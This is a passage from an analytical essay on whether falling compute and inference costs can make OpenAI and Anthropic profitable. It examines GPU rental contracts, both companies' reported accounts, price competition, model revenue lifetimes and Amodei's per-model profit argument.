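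4.6-fold growth is still less than half of tenfold, but the demand figures date from May and the trend may have changed since. Phillips reports that AI use was still surging in November, while spending on it had slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. Some were finding that a fairly cheap model was good enough, which also reduces the computing they need for each task.

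### Short contracts and long ones

A company can rent accelerators by the hour or commit to a large cluster for five years. SemiAnalysis found that AI developers dominate the longest contracts, which often cover 50 megawatts of capacity or more. These contracts help create the supply, because a builder can borrow against the guaranteed income.

Short commitments cost far more than long ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared contracts by the yearly price of a megawatt. SemiAnalysis says 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 480 per megawatt, so the same prices can be converted to an hourly rent per chip.

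| Commitment | Price per megawatt-year | Approximate rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | $40m | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, estimate) | $22m–$50m | $5.20–$11.90 |
| Three years (IREN) | over $20m | over $4.80 |
| Five years (IREN and Nscale) | $9.7m–$18.7m | $2.30–$4.40 |
| Construction cost spread over five years | $8.6m–$11.4m | $2.00–$2.70 |

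CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale all rent out accelerators. Converting their contracts to a price per accelerator-hour gives only rough figures, because the contracts cover different chips and some of the long ones may predate the worst of the shortage. Still, the short-term price is close to Ornn's December figure for the B200, and five-year customers pay between a quarter and just under half of that short-term price.

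Anthropic has bought both kinds of capacity. According to Epoch AI, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Roughly $5 billion of that went to higher-cost short-term capacity. Most of the $5 billion may have gone to SpaceX, which Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month under a deal that Cape Fear Advisors say can be ended with 90 days' notice after an initial period.

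If Anthropic paid about $40 million per megawatt-year for its short-term capacity, five-year contracts would have provided the same capacity for between $1.2 billion and $2.3 billion. The difference, at least $2.7 billion in one quarter, is nearly three times its operating profit in the previous quarter. This only roughly indicates what scarcity cost the company, because it had to get the capacity quickly and may not have wanted it for five years.

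Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total roughly $895 billion, and one estimate puts OpenAI's at $665 billion. At its third-quarter rate of about $40 billion a year, Anthropic would take 22 years to spend $895 billion on computing. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, it would reach that total in about two and a half years. The commitments are therefore reasonable only if the company expects to keep growing very fast.

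Long contracts protect a company from rising rents but can keep it from benefiting when they fall. Suppose a company agrees to rent chips at $4.40 an hour each for five years, and the market rent drops to $2 after two years. The company can still lower its cost per token by getting more tokens from each chip, but so can a rival that rents the same chips for less than half the price. If the rival passes its saving on to customers, the first company must either accept a smaller margin or lose business.

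A company that has committed to spend a fixed sum with a supplier gets more computing if prices fall, but one that has leased particular machines at a fixed rate does not. Both must pay even if demand is lower than expected, so spending that would otherwise fall with the number of tokens sold behaves like a fixed cost in the profit equation.

### Signs that the shortage may end

High rents encourage companies to build more capacity. 中财网 reports that at December's B200 rent, a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months. SemiAnalysis estimates that a similar chip costs $1.86 an hour to own and run, and the December rent is almost five times that. This gap is unlikely to last once companies can add capacity freely. After the 2023 shortage, the H100's rent fell by more than three-quarters in about a year.

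By late November 2026, some customers had more capacity than they wanted. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was returning chips and that SpaceX had cut its rental price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (which include the B200) from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had noticed AI startups quietly trying to rent out surplus servers.

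Other evidence from the same weeks suggests that the market was still tight. 中财网 reports that indexes from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn showed stable rents, apart from a small one-off fall that it attributes to regulatory changes. SpaceX's price was well above Ornn's B200 figure even after the cut, so SpaceX may simply have been charging too much. Parekh also points to new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which could free up capacity for American companies without any fall in their demand. Unsold servers don't rule out a shortage of working accelerators, because customers can't use a server until someone finds a data centre for it.

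In a similar dispute in the summer, Zitron argued that Meta's talk of leasing out its computing power was a sign that it had overbuilt. The newsletter ARPU replied that rents would be crashing if the market had too much capacity, but AWS had just raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20 per cent. Rents rose further over the following months, so ARPU was right about the market as a whole, though Meta may still have bought more than it needed.

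Investors have become more doubtful about companies that rent out accelerators, whose shares fell in October 2026. According to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), buyers of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds wanted returns of 15 to 16 per cent by early November, although most of its existing debt, which relies on customers with good credit, cost 7 per cent. The fall in shares may reflect an expectation of lower rents, but it is weak evidence of a glut. SemiAnalysis noted in spring that such shares were near the bottom of their recent range while rents were rising. Expensive borrowing could also prolong the shortage by stopping some data centres from being built.

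Nvidia is working against that effect. 中财网 reports that the company has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. The guarantees should help those customers keep buying chips, but if demand then falls short, even more capacity will sit unused.

Forecasts offer little help with the timing. Techzine's prediction of a collapse appeared just as rents reached their low point. In April 2026, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cited a Bank of America projection that demand would exceed supply through 2029, but the signs of surplus in November came much sooner than that. If rents do fall, Anthropic and OpenAI will save on short-term rentals and future contracts, but much less on the machines they have already leased at fixed rates.

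## What the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show

OpenAI would have lost about $13.4 billion in 2025 even with no cost of revenue, because it spent more on research than it made in sales. Anthropic came much closer to covering its expenses, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Slightly cheaper computing would have made that quarter profitable.

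The table shows both companies' results in billions of dollars. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports figures from the company's audited statements, which the Financial Times verified. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙) summarises documents on the first quarter of 2026 that OpenAI gave its shareholders, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) covers the third quarter. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it amended in November, before selling shares to the public, and Sacra's *Anthropic* sets out most of them.

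| $ billion | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, Q1 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 16.96 |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 3.5 | | | |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 8.6 | | | |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 2.9 (with administration) | | | |
| Administration | 1.57 | | | | |
| Compute and infrastructure | | | | 5.6 | 9.86 |
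| All other expenses | | | | 5.0 | 7.66 |
| Total expenses | 33.98 | 15.0 | 23.5 | 10.6 | 17.52 |
| Operating result | −20.92 | −9.3 | −13.5 | +0.97 | −0.57 |

Press reports of OpenAI's third quarter give only its revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. This loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The table adds this pay to the loss because, although it uses no cash, it reduces existing owners' stakes.

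### What the companies spend per dollar of revenue

In 2025 OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Of that, 57 cents went to cost of revenue, $1.47 to research, 44 cents to sales and marketing, and 12 cents to administration. In 2024 it had spent $3.37 per dollar of revenue, so growth was bringing the company closer to covering its expenses. The ratio stopped improving in the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI spent $2.63 per dollar of revenue, including $1.51 on research.

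Revenue rose by $3.3 billion, or almost 50 per cent, from the second quarter to the third, and the adjusted operating margin improved from −150 to −109 per cent. Adjusted expenses rose by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with $1.24 of extra expense. If that ratio held, the margin would keep improving, but the company would never make a profit.

Anthropic spent $1.03 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, including 58 cents on compute and infrastructure. Its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributes the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

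Anthropic is also less exposed to the flat-fee problem. Customers who pay by use provided 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions provided the rest.

The two revenue figures aren't fully comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing expense, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. If a partner kept $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic would report revenue of $100 and OpenAI $80, but both would earn the same profit.

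### Free users and OpenAI's gross margin

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 imply a gross margin of 43 per cent, on revenue of $13.07 billion and cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues instead use a reported margin of 33 per cent, which implies a cost of about $8.8 billion. They also cite reporting that OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on inference for paying users, which leaves about $4 billion for free users.

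The two margins probably leave out different costs. The 33 per cent figure counts inference for free users but apparently not the roughly 20 per cent of revenue that OpenAI had agreed to pay Microsoft, which would have been about $2.6 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues note that standard accounting would put this payment in cost of revenue. If OpenAI did that and counted inference for free users as marketing, inference for paying users plus Microsoft's share would come to $7.1 billion, close to the $7.5 billion in the accounts. The marketing line, which grew fivefold in a year, is also large enough to include the $4 billion for free users.

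Sevilla and colleagues had noticed a similar mismatch before the accounts leaked. One press report put OpenAI's marketing spending at $300 million for 2024. Another put it at $2 billion for the first half of 2025, and said this was nearly double the total for 2024. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that only the second report's figures included free use. The accounts give $1.11 billion for 2024, which agrees with the second report.

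Microsoft's bills are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In 2025 OpenAI recorded $6.05 billion of Microsoft's charges as cost of revenue but only $0.53 billion as sales and marketing. If Microsoft's servers handled most free conversations and OpenAI treated them as marketing, the marketing figure should have been several billion dollars. Perhaps other cloud companies served many of the free users, or OpenAI records some of their use as cost of revenue.

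The choice greatly affects the gross margin. OpenAI's margin in 2025 was about 66 per cent if only inference for paying users is counted. If cost of revenue included both Microsoft's share and all free use, the margin would be about 12 per cent. The choice does not change the operating loss, which was $20.92 billion.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for calling free use marketing, because some free users later subscribe. But few do, and OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to some users. Once free users bring in advertising revenue, their inference is a direct cost of earning it. Free use costs $4 billion a year, or about $5 for each of roughly 850 million people. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without user growth, which would cover anywhere from half the cost of free use to more than all of it.

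Cheaper inference should help OpenAI more reliably with free users than with paying customers, because free users already pay nothing and can't ask for a lower price. OpenAI would still lose the saving if it gave them larger models or longer answers.

Sources also disagree about the margin for early 2026. 龙 compares 39 per cent in the first quarter with 33 per cent a year before and concludes that the cost of serving each unit fell. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, compares the same figure with 42 per cent for the whole of 2025 and sees a decline. Both can be right if the margin rose during 2025 and then fell.

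Neither comparison shows how far the cost of a token fell, because gross margin depends only on the ratio of cost to price, c ÷ p. A rise from 33 to 39 per cent means that serving customers cost 61 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 67. If the average price per token halved over the year, the cost per token fell by slightly more than half. If the price fell by 90 per cent, the cost fell by about 91 per cent. Large technical savings can therefore barely change a company's margin when prices fall almost as much as costs.

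### Anthropic's compute line includes training

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense covers training and research as well as inference, and Sacra warns that it can't be used to calculate a gross margin. But it does give a rough minimum for the margin after inference. The expense took 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, and inference was only part of it, so that margin must have been above 42 per cent. If a third of the expense went to training and research, the margin would have been about 61 per cent, before costs such as customer support.

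Much of Anthropic's computing in the last quarter of 2025 must have gone into building models. Its revenue that quarter was less than 70 cents for every dollar spent on computing, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Yet in December the company was projecting a gross margin of around 40 per cent, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Treating all computing spending as a serving cost could therefore wrongly suggest that Anthropic was selling Claude at a heavy loss.

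By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was 2.08 times the compute expense. The ratio fell back to 1.72 in the third quarter, when the compute expense grew by more than 75 per cent and revenue by 47 per cent. The ratio depends on hardware rents, model efficiency, the prices customers pay and the amount of training, so one can't tell from it which of these caused the change.

### Net losses that mostly cost no cash

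Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue. Its operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion. Revaluing convertible notes and similar financial instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of the difference.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can convert the loan into one per cent of its shares. If the company's value rises to $500 billion, the note is worth about $5 billion, and the company reports a loss of $4 billion. When the investor converts, the company doesn't pay out that $4 billion in cash, but the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses Anthropic's first-half loss as the result of a rising share value and calls the company profitable. That is fair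 as a description of its cash flow, but Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in that half-year.

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.35 billion, of which $41.55 billion came from a revaluation when the company changed its legal structure. OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of the total loss to other owners, leaving the $38.5 billion reported in headlines. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) states that removing the revaluation leaves an underlying loss of about $8 billion. But subtracting the revaluation from the full net loss leaves $18.8 billion, which is much closer to the operating loss.

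Cash flow can also look better than the operating result, partly because share-based pay uses no cash. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months. OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, well under half its operating loss. The timing of bills and customer payments affects these figures too, so a single quarter's figure can be misleading.

### What free inference would have changed

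The test most favorable to the reply sets the cost of inference to zero and leaves revenue unchanged. The next table does this for OpenAI in 2025, then removes further expenses.

| Expenses removed | OpenAI's operating result, 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | −$20.9 billion |
| All cost of revenue | −$13.4 billion |
| All cost of revenue, and $4 billion of free use booked as marketing | −$9.4 billion |
| All cost of revenue, and all sales and marketing | −$7.7 billion |
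| All cost of revenue, and Microsoft's charges for research | −$2.8 billion |
| All cost of revenue, all sales and marketing, and Microsoft's charges for research | +$2.9 billion |

OpenAI may have booked some of the inference for free users as marketing. Removing the whole marketing line excludes any such inference, along with the sales staff and advertising that helped bring in the revenue. OpenAI would still have lost $7.7 billion, because research and administration together cost that much more than customers paid.

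The same conclusion holds for the first quarter of 2026. With no cost of revenue, OpenAI would have lost $5.8 billion instead of $9.3 billion. Its third-quarter cost of revenue isn't public, but even the adjusted loss exceeded its revenue. Free inference could have eliminated that loss only if OpenAI had spent more than $1.09 on inference for each dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's $567 million gap is slightly less than 6 per cent of its compute bill for the quarter. If only half the computing served customers, inference would have had to be 11 or 12 per cent cheaper to close the gap. If only 25 per cent did, inference would have had to be 23 per cent cheaper. Both reductions are small by the standards of recent years.

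But the calculation assumes that Anthropic would have kept its prices the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is more than the operating loss. Customers may have used more because prices were lower, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have made a profit without the cuts. Still, price cuts of this size can easily cancel out a 6 per cent saving on computing.

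Both sides of the dispute have cited the OpenAI accounts that Zitron published. Zitron concluded that OpenAI's losses were growing so fast that its route to profitability was unclear, whereas Obsolete relied on the fact that revenue exceeded the cost of revenue. Both report the figures correctly but use different lines of the same statement.

However, Obsolete's point weakens the argument that falling inference costs will make OpenAI profitable. If serving paying customers already makes money, most of the loss must come from something else. According to the accounts, it comes from research, which cost two and a half times as much as serving customers in 2025.

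### The reply that research gets cheaper too

Defenders can answer that research spending also goes mostly to computing, so the same fall in costs should reduce it. OpenAI's research spending in 2025 included $10.59 billion in charges from Microsoft, or 55 per cent of the total. Zitron thinks these charges were most likely for training models. Computing's share could be higher, because OpenAI may also have bought computing for research from other suppliers.

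If computing had cost a tenth as much and OpenAI had bought the same amount, it would have saved up to $6.8 billion on cost of revenue, $9.5 billion on Microsoft's research charges and, if it books free use as marketing, $3.6 billion on free use. Its operating loss would have been about $1 billion. The arithmetic therefore supports the argument, provided that OpenAI spends none of the saving on more computing.

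That condition is hard to meet because OpenAI has to keep developing better models. Training a model as good as last year's gets much cheaper, but OpenAI can't charge as much for it as for this year's best model. Like a customer who always buys the newest model, OpenAI misses much of the savings as a given level of capability gets cheaper. Falling chip prices would reduce the cost of each experiment, but researchers can spend the savings on more experiments.

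OpenAI's spending suggests that it has done so. Its research cost $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, then ran at a rate of $34 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026, while the cost of reaching a given capability fell several-fold a year. Research spending per dollar of revenue did fall, from $2.11 in 2024 to $1.47 in 2025, but only because revenue grew even faster. Sevilla and colleagues mention the possibility that research costs will keep rising in step with revenue, and in early 2026 they did.

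Cheaper inference would make growth more useful, because a company with a higher gross margin needs less revenue to cover its other expenses:

revenue needed to break even = expenses other than cost of revenue ÷ gross margin

| OpenAI's other expenses | At its actual gross margin | At a gross margin of 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $26.5 billion (2025) | $62 billion | $33 billion |
| $46 billion a year (first-quarter 2026 rate) | $119 billion | $57 billion |

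OpenAI told investors that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of September 2026. At a gross margin of 80 per cent, that would have covered all the expenses in the 2025 accounts and left more than $13 billion. It would not have covered expenses at their early 2026 rate, and they have risen since. Some of the other expenses may come from free use, which would also get cheaper, so the table may somewhat understate how much cheaper inference could help. Even so, OpenAI's sales have grown almost fourfold since 2025 but are still below its spending.

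Anthropic's record is more mixed. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue grew 144 per cent while its computing expense grew roughly 65 per cent, and it made its $974 million profit. This could mean that Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to keep its gains, but accelerators were scarce in the spring, so it may have been unable to buy as much computing as it wanted. In the third quarter it spent more on computing relative to revenue. At the second quarter's ratio, it would have spent about $1.7 billion less and made a profit of about $1.1 billion.

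OpenAI doesn't expect to turn its savings from cheaper inference into profit soon. 龙 reports that it forecast using $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, and 张 reports that its internal forecasts show it breaking even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. It had about $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026. On those forecasts, that money would run out shortly before the end of 2027, and OpenAI would then depend on investors for at least a year before cheaper computing or higher sales could support it.

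## Who keeps the savings: competition and short model lifetimes

If costs fall for every seller, each can afford to undercut the others, so prices tend to fall too. A model company therefore keeps the savings only if it has something its rivals lack, usually a better model. Such a model rarely stays ahead for more than a few months.

### Two sellers

Suppose companies A and B sell equally good models, and each pays $6 to serve a million tokens. At a price of $10, either could take the other's customers by charging $9. The other would answer with $8, and the cuts would stop only at $6, where neither makes a profit. If the cost then halves to $3, the price falls to $3 too. Buyers get the whole saving, and neither company makes any profit from sales to spend on research.

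Now suppose customers will pay $5 more per million for A's tokens because A's model makes fewer mistakes. B can't charge less than its cost of $6 for long, so A can charge just under $11 and keep $5. When both costs halve, B can go down to $3, which forces A down to $8. A still keeps $5 because its model is better, but the saving goes to the buyers, and A gains from it only if they use more tokens at the lower price.

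| Case | A's cost | B's cost | A's price | A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models | $6 | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| Equal models, both costs halve | $3 | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| A's model is worth $5 more | $6 | $6 | $11 | $5 |
| A's model is worth $5 more, both costs halve | $3 | $3 | $8 | $5 |
| Equal models, only A's cost halves | $3 | $6 | $6 | $3 |
| Equal models, neither dares to undercut $10 | $6 | $6 | $10 | $4 |
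| Neither dares to undercut $10, both costs halve | $3 | $3 | $10 | $7 |

Switching costs let a company charge more, as a better model does. If moving from A to B would cost a customer the equivalent of $2 per million tokens, A can charge $2 more than B. A company keeps the saving from cheaper inference only if its rivals' costs don't fall too, or if there are so few sellers that each avoids starting a price war. A chip shortage also discourages price wars, since a company with no spare capacity can't serve its rival's customers.

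Google is the company most likely to have cheaper hardware, because it runs its models on its own chips. It also profits when customers choose Claude, since Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud. Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026, but that the four largest companies still held 81 per cent of the market. With so few large sellers, prices can stay above cost, but no company can ignore its rivals' prices.

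### Cuts and increases in 2026

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cuts Prices on Select Models to Make High-Volume Work Economical* (2026). Luna's price fell from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. OpenAI did not change subscription fees or the price of Sol, the high-end model in the series, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：将GPT-5.6Luna的价格下调80%*.

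Dunya News' *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra models* (2026) presents the cuts as a response to cheaper Chinese rivals, while 张 says that more efficient inference made them possible. Both explanations can be true, because competition pushes companies to pass lower costs on to customers. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. Unless the old price was more than five times the cost of serving the model, OpenAI must have either lowered that cost or accepted a loss on each token.

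After the cut, OpenAI had to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue. By mid-August, Luna was the third most used model on the OpenRouter marketplace, measured in tokens, according to Sacra. That suggests the lower price attracted customers, but the ranking doesn't show whether usage grew fivefold.

Anthropic lowered prices less visibly, through cheaper new models and contract discounts. Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Opus 4.7 did in April.

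These reductions cost $600 million in the third quarter, Nolan reports. That was about 5 per cent of second-quarter revenue. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use and other changes must have added about $6 billion. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar had argued that Anthropic could make up for falling prices if use grew faster than the price per token fell, as it did that quarter.

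Anthropic's operating margin, excluding share-based pay and donations, still fell from 19 to 15 per cent. In its filing, the company blames this mainly on expensive short-term computing. But if customers had used just as much at the old prices, the margin would have been about 18 per cent. The price cuts may have mattered nearly as much as the short-term computing, although some of the extra use probably came from the lower prices.

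There is also good evidence of pricing power. Fable 5.1, Anthropic's model for long, demanding projects, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.7. Customers pay this even though much cheaper models are available. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing has also more than doubled since late 2025, though this could be partly because a smaller share of that spending now goes to training.

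However, high prices can reflect high costs. Output is priced at five times the input rate for Opus and six times for Sol and Luna. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) attributes the difference to the memory traffic required to generate text, not to a decision about profit margins.

Investors seem to expect Anthropic to keep a large part of its future savings. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the same analyst put the company's margin at 44 per cent and said it would have to reach 70 per cent to justify the expected share price. Serving costs and other direct expenses would have to fall from 56 to 30 cents per dollar of revenue. To achieve this, the cost per token would have to fall by 46 per cent if prices stayed the same, or by 73 per cent if they halved.

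### Open-weight rivals and distillation

Open-weight models give the labs' customers a cheaper alternative, and businesses now have fewer reasons to avoid Chinese ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Sacra reports that American hosts such as Fireworks offer it on US servers and don't retain customers' data. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a critic of high AI bills who says some open models "are as good without the price tag".

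Some of the big labs' customers become their competitors. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, offers its users the labs' frontier models but also built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5. The essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* points out that such a company can record which code changes its users prefer and train its own model on them.

Rivals can also catch up through distillation. A rival collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and tasks, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce similar text. At the price of Opus 5.5, 100 billion tokens of answers would cost $2 million. The rival still has to pay for its own training and needs a capable model to start from, but it avoids much of the research behind those answers.

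*How the AI Labs Make Profit* estimates that open-weight developers use distillation to catch up with the frontier in 6 to 12 months. It gives no evidence for this, but Epoch AI found a similar delay for open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. A distilled model may do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, so the real gap could be longer. Even so, when a company sells access to its model at a high price, competitors can use the outputs they buy to copy it.

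The essay's solution is for labs to stop selling their best models and use them in their own businesses, such as financial trading or drug discovery. Rivals then couldn't distil those models. But the strategy can drive away customers. After Anthropic launched a product for lawyers, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. An AI lab may also lack the skills to run a drug company.

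### How long a model earns money

Zhang and colleagues used OpenRouter's weekly sales to measure how quickly models lose their customers. They counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth by capability among the models on sale when it arrived, and tracked its share of the marketplace's revenue from its fifth week. The median frontier model lost half its share within twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty. After a year it kept about 4 per cent of its original share.

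Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely customers treat one company's models as substitutes. Price cuts on existing models explained almost none of the loss, so an ageing model's margin per token can look healthy even as it loses nearly all its customers.

How quickly a frontier model loses share depends on the type of work. Its share of programming use halves in nine weeks, which is bad for Anthropic because so much of its business is coding. In role-play, halving takes 29 weeks, and in translation Zhang and colleagues found no decline.

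These are shares of a fast-growing market. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned roughly as many dollars as before. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, that model's sales would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by editing one line of code. Large companies that have tested a model carefully switch more slowly, while a lab's own chatbot usually moves everyone to the new model at once.

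Short model lifetimes limit how much a company gains by making an existing model cheaper to run. An improvement that arrives a year after launch applies to a model that most customers have stopped using. The company can use the same technique in its next model, but it sets that model's price after considering its rivals' latest prices.

### Amodei's argument

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a lab's annual losses can hide a series of profitable models. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) quotes an example he gave to Stripe co-founder John Collison. In it, each model brings in twice what it cost to train, but the next one costs ten times as much to train.

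| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

If each model were a separate company, the first would have spent $100 million and earned $200 million. The losses come from training a much more expensive model every year.

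Amodei mentions inference costs but leaves them out of the numbers. To include them, let T be the cost of training a model, k its revenue per dollar of training, m the gross margin on that revenue, and g the factor by which training costs grow from one model to the next:

profit on one model = (m × k − 1) × T

company's profit in a year = (m × k − g) × T

With Amodei's k of 2, a model makes money only if its gross margin is above 50 per cent. At the 40 per cent margin Anthropic projected in December 2025, a model would have lost 20 cents per dollar of training, whereas at 70 per cent it would have earned 40 cents. Cheaper inference could therefore make an unprofitable model profitable if prices hold. The company as a whole still loses money until m × k exceeds g, and at Amodei's tenfold growth no gross margin would be high enough.

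Dubach adds that the argument depends on customers continuing to pay twice the training cost as that cost rises from millions to billions of dollars. They may not pay that much if an open-weight model does the same work six months later.

### A test with GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5 in a January 2026 study for Epoch AI with Exponential View, and revised the figures in March. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so they counted all the company's sales between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's release on 11 December.

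| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference, including free users | $4 billion |
| Staff who run and support the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing, without free use | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

After inference costs, gross profit is about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30 per cent. Other running costs use up nearly all of that, and Microsoft's share of revenue, about $1.2 billion, turns what remains into a loss. Even before those deductions, gross profit covers only 40 per cent of the cost of research. At that rate GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to cover the full amount, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

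Several of these numbers rest on rough assumptions. Sevilla and colleagues estimated inference spending for GPT-5's months by dividing OpenAI's reported spending for the whole year in proportion to revenue. If GPT-5 was cheaper to run than the models before it, they underestimated its margin. They also assumed that 40 per cent of staff pay went to running products, because about 40 per cent of computing did.

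The audited accounts that leaked later support their conclusion. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research in 2025, not the $15 billion they assumed, so four months at that average rate would cost $6.4 billion. The margin in the accounts is much higher, about 66 per cent, if only inference for paying users is counted, but the resulting gross profit of $4 billion is still less than the research cost.

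The choice of which research spending to count is harder to defend. Sevilla and colleagues counted all of OpenAI's research spending between the release of o3 in April and the launch of GPT-5, including failed experiments and work on other projects, though they acknowledge that some of this research will help later models such as GPT-6. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for the view that research outlasts a single model. They estimate that the capability lead a developer carries from one model to the next shrinks by 40 to 50 per cent a year, while a single model loses about 96 per cent of its revenue share.

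But if part of GPT-5's research bill belongs to later models, part of the bill for earlier models must also belong to GPT-5. Suppose half of each period's research benefits the next model, and OpenAI spent $4 billion in the period before it spent the $5 billion. GPT-5's share would be half of each amount, or $4.5 billion in total, which is more than twice its gross profit. If spending had been the same in both periods, the two adjustments would have cancelled out. The objection makes a large difference only if research spending is growing very fast or most of it is for models still far from release.

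The result depends heavily on which expenses count as part of a model's cost. Amodei's example includes only training, and Zhang and colleagues cite a range of $100 million to $1 billion for a frontier training run. GPT-5's gross profit would have covered a run of that size at least twice, but not the experiments and salaries that made the run possible. Amodei therefore describes a way a profitable lab could look unprofitable, but the evidence is against this being the case for OpenAI in 2025.

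Zhang and colleagues also calculate how much a model must sell soon after launch to succeed. If its gross margin is 60 per cent and the market grows about as fast as the large labs' revenue, its annual sales rate a month after launch must be 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost. A model that cost $5 billion to develop would need a rate of $13 billion to $16 billion a year. At GPT-5's margin of 30 per cent, it would need $26 billion to $31 billion, more than OpenAI's entire sales rate of just over $20 billion at the end of 2025.

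### If the companies stopped racing

Amodei expects the losses to end in one of two ways. Models may become so large that companies can't build bigger ones, leaving "a large, very profitable business". Or models may stop improving, in which case the companies write off the last round of spending and carry on at their existing size.

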